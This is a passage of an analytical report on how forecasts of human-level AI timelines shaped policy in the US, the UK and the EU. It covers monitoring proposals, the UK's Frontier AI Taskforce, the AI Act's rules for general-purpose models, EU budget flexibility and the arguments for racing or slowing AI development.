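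The forecasts show roughly how much each year of delay raises the chance that advanced AI arrives before a policy is ready. In the published 2023 ESPAI results, the chance of HLMI rises by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. In Metaculus's January 2025 forecast for its harder question, the chance rises by about six points a year between 2027 and 2031. If a security program takes five years to build and starts in 2022, it is ready in 2027, when the chance that advanced AI has already arrived is 10% in the ESPAI results and 25% in the Metaculus forecast. If it starts in 2025, it is ready in 2030, when the chances are 16% and 44%.

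Even a government that expected AGI in 2060 therefore had reason to start monitoring early. The White House accepted this in 2016 and also argued that the right policies were almost the same either way.

### What became of the 2016 monitoring proposals

The US National Science and Technology Council asked its AI subcommittee to track milestones toward general AI and report on them to senior officials. The subcommittee continued after the Obama administration ended. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, was encouraged that the White House had continued the council's AI work and raised its standing, but complained that wording in the 2016 research plan had limited the plan's influence.

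Officials do not seem to have published regular reports on milestones afterward. They may have written private ones, since the council had asked the subcommittee only to consider publishing. The later work they made public was mostly about other subjects. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* covers agencies' research and development, and NIST, the federal standards agency, told Congress that the subcommittee had created a coordinator for AI standards.

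Nobody seems to have been watching the council's milestones very closely. By March 2023, GPT-4 could do everything in the council's translation milestone, including writing poetry in Russian. The closest thing to an official acknowledgment was a cautious remark about GPT-4 in that year's research plan.

The government left the repeated expert surveys that the council favored to private groups such as AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, although it had relevant experience. Sarma and colleagues note that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which showed that systematic scoring could identify people who were much more accurate than usual. Congress did not order an official study of the path to AGI until December 2025.

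A belief that general AI was decades away probably made monitoring easier to neglect. But a new administration took office three months after the council made its proposals, and new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects whatever they think of the forecasts. The evidence fits both explanations.

### Britain's taskforce changes its purpose

In 2023, seven years after the White House report, Britain became the first G7 country with a team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The team began as a program to help Britain build and use AI.

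On April 24, 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives mostly economic reasons. Wide use of such models might triple the growth rate of national productivity, and the country needed its own "sovereign" capabilities. The money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. The announcement presents safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology.

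Eight weeks later, Sunak chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. The budget was still £100 million, but the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn as a key focus for the coming months. Companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

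The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 can explain why Britain set up a taskforce that spring, and both announcements mention ChatGPT. It is a weaker explanation for the change of purpose, because both products were already available in April. Warnings from researchers are a better explanation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about their fears in early May, according to the Macau Daily Times' *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24 to discuss safe development. Britain's wish to host a summit may have mattered just as much, because it would need something to show its guests.

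None of these announcements gives a date for AGI. In September, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) explained the taskforce's work by arguing that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and that one better at modeling biology could increase biological threats. It argued that testing for these risks had to be independent, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Officials thus acted because they expected AI to keep improving, and they did not need to know when it would match people at everything.

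Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce, gave TIME a more practical reason. Governments had protocols for talking to one another, he said, but until 2023 they had none for OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials had themselves developed earlier technologies with comparable risks, such as nuclear weapons, and could see how the work was going.

The expert surveys can't have caused the change. The latest one available in the spring of 2023 still put HLMI at about 2059, and the survey that gave a date of 2047 took place four months after Hogarth's appointment. Metaculus forecasts had fallen steeply a year earlier, but the announcements don't cite them.

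Sunak's government modeled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, with a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce had a working team within about four months. A government can evidently build testing capacity quickly when its prime minister wants it. But Britain recruited from a field of AI safety research that had been much smaller in 2016, when there were also fewer advanced models to test.

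### Public money for safety research

There is no reliable total for public spending on AI safety research before 2023. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but that figure does not separate out safety research. Any total would also depend on how safety research is defined, since work on making self-driving cars reliable could count. Hogarth said on his appointment that AI safety had been "under-resourced" until then, even as capabilities accelerated.

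The £100 million is the best available figure for the period afterwards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says Britain was investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation. If that is right, every other government was spending less than about £100 million on this in late 2023. Britain's spending on safety may have been lower than that too, because the original plan included public services and infrastructure. For comparison, the UK government had promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing resources for AI research.

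In these figures, public money for work on advanced AI first appears as a separate item in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Even in the country that claimed to spend the most, it was about a ninth of the money promised for computing.

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows more clearly how believing there was still time could affect a decision. The original proposal placed no duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and legislators took more than two years to agree on such duties.

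| Date | Stage | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council of the EU | None, by explicit exemption |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council of the EU | Some high-risk requirements, where high-risk use is possible |
| December 2022 | Agreed position of the Council of the EU | Similar, with the details left for later |
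| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | A dedicated set of rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Agreement on the final law | Basic duties for all, more for models with systemic risk |
| August 2025 | Duties take effect | As agreed, but the Commission cannot yet enforce them |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The first draft of the AI Act to deal with general-purpose systems left them out of the rules. The Council of the EU's progress report on the Act (2021) explains that a company would become responsible for such a system if it gave the system a particular purpose and sold it for that purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a recital under which developing or selling the system did not, "as such, trigger any of the requirements".

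France, which next chaired the negotiations among member states, proposed the reverse in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that developers would have had to meet tailored requirements before selling a general-purpose system, and to help companies that built on it comply with the law. By December, the member states had agreed to apply some requirements to such systems. According to their press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a later legal act would specify how, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

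Accounts of what happened next differ. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says ChatGPT caught policymakers off guard and led them to change the law significantly. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls that story incomplete. Uuk helped shape the rules on general-purpose models and works for the Future of Life Institute, which warned of the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. This makes Uuk an interested party, but the French draft supports Uuk's account.

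Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the work in the European Parliament, put more weight on ChatGPT. The Macau Daily Times reports that lawmakers had not been sure whether general-purpose systems needed rules, and quotes him as saying that any doubt "quickly vanished" after ChatGPT. Members postponed a committee vote planned for April 26, 2023 so that they could reconsider their text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. By June, Parliament wanted separate rules for foundation models.

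Both accounts can be right. Early warnings put general-purpose AI on the agenda, and ChatGPT led legislators to write detailed duties into the law itself. Tudorache also said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in the autumn of 2022 member states had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. If so, a judgment about timing affected the law, because governments put off the details when they thought they had time. But that judgment was about the market for AI products, and nobody is known to have defended it with a forecast of AGI.

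Longer-term beliefs may instead have mattered by influencing who worked on the law. Tudorache became interested in AI in 2015 after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*, and entered Parliament in 2019 determined to work on regulating it. Ideas about very advanced AI thus helped bring one of the law's main authors to the subject years before a product persuaded his colleagues.

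Sarma and colleagues observe that no single capability milestone has so far changed policy dramatically, and the AI Act fits that observation. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that one model could do many different tasks, but Parliament rewrote its text after millions of people had begun using a chatbot. A compromise from late 2023 took account of both capability and wide use, proposing to identify the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them and by their number of business users (Council of the EU, 2023).

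The late change did less harm than it might have because legislators were still negotiating the law. If they had adopted the original proposal a year before ChatGPT, they would have had to reopen a finished law to add the rules. Uuk also credits the law with creating an office that can update and enforce the rules. By July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, and the Commission had recruited 60 independent experts to advise on general-purpose models and warn of systemic risks.

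The full process still took five years and three months, from the Commission's proposal to the start of enforcement of these duties. At the same speed, a law proposed in December 2026 would become enforceable in about March 2032. Metaculus's latest forecast puts the chance that the criteria of its harder question will be met by then at about 56%, while the LEAP experts' answers from the spring imply about 9% for AGI.

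### An EU budget with room for surprise

The European Commission's proposed budget for 2028–2034 is one of the few large spending plans whose design an official has linked to unpredictable progress in AI. In May 2025, von der Leyen cited an early date for human-like reasoning in AI to argue that the budget should be flexible. The Commission proposed the budget, worth almost €2 trillion, that July.

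In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, von der Leyen said that the current budget, designed in 2018 and 2019, fixes 90% of its resources in advance. The next budget would leave more to annual decisions and add a crisis mechanism of almost €400 billion, equal to about a fifth of the budget. She cited the pandemic, the energy crisis and Russia's war in Ukraine as reasons, but not AI, and said that nobody could foresee what 2033 or 2034 would look like.

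In November, von der Leyen (2025) told the European Parliament that geopolitics or AI might deeply transform the world by 2034 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the EP plenary debate*). She proposed that the EU's institutions agree on priorities each year instead of relying on one decision every seven years.

The crises are probably enough to explain the proposal. Each one had forced the EU to search for money at short notice, so the Commission would have had much the same reason to ask for flexibility without AI. The early AI date was an extra argument. Still, a budget that governments can redirect suits an uncertain forecast well, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a year.

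This flexibility would not necessarily make the EU respond quickly. The crisis mechanism is for severe crises, and von der Leyen did not say whether a sudden advance in AI would count before it caused any damage. She also told Parliament that almost a quarter of the current budget, around €340 billion, would not have reached its recipients by the end of 2027. Even if the EU can change its priorities every year, it may still need several years to spend the money.

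### Short timelines as a reason to race

People who expect AGI soon disagree about what governments should do. A short timeline is a reason to go faster if the first country to build AGI could control it and would gain a lasting advantage, but a reason to slow down if nobody yet knows how to control it. The US-China Commission favored going faster in 2024, when it proposed a crash program to build AGI. The AI company employees who asked for tools to slow development in 2026 leaned toward slowing down. Sarma and colleagues report a similar division among security analysts, some of whom see the greatest danger in the uncertain period before AGI and others in the race.

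Competition with China was driving American policy before short timelines became common. China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2021, when surveys still put HLMI at about 2060, the National Security Commission asked Congress for $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. Negele and colleagues write that many people now see export controls on advanced chips, the use of AI weapons in Ukraine and large investments in computing as signs of strategic competition. All of these make sense even if AI is only an important military and economic technology. The expectation of AGI changed the goal that some advisers proposed, but there is little evidence that it created the race.

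Officials and their advisers have opposed regulation both when they expected advanced AI soon and when they thought it was far off. In 2016, when the White House expected general AI to be decades away, people who answered its request for comments generally thought broad regulation of AI research would be unwise at that time. In 2026, the Treasury rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not stop. The people and their arguments differed, but their similar conclusions suggest that forecasts often influence policy less than what the people using them already want.

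### The cost of acting too early

A government can also make the opposite mistake and prepare for an AGI that does not come. Sarma and colleagues give the arguments on both sides. If preparations begin in the 2020s and transformative AI arrives only in 2050, the apparent loss is some early spending on testing, technical staff and monitoring, which remain useful. But badly designed rules could burden start-ups more than large companies, restrict open-source development and hold back AI tools that help defend against attacks. Money spent on a remote danger also can't be spent on present ones. The argument that being unprepared would be worse can, if taken far enough, justify almost any level of spending.

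No well-documented case has been found in which a government imposed costly measures because of a specific AGI date that proved wrong. The closest precedent is probably the American Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, though it reflected excessive optimism about AI rather than premature preparation for AGI.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that acting early does little harm. Governments have hardly ever adopted a date for AGI, so they have had few chances to act on a wrong one. The harm would also be harder to see than that of a disaster because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

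The harm from an early mistake depends largely on how easily a government can reverse it. Trump ended Biden's executive order within 15 months of its signing, and the European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. The program the US-China Commission recommended would be harder to undo because it would rely on multiyear contracts with companies. If AGI turned out to be decades away, the government could still owe them money for years after learning of the mistake.
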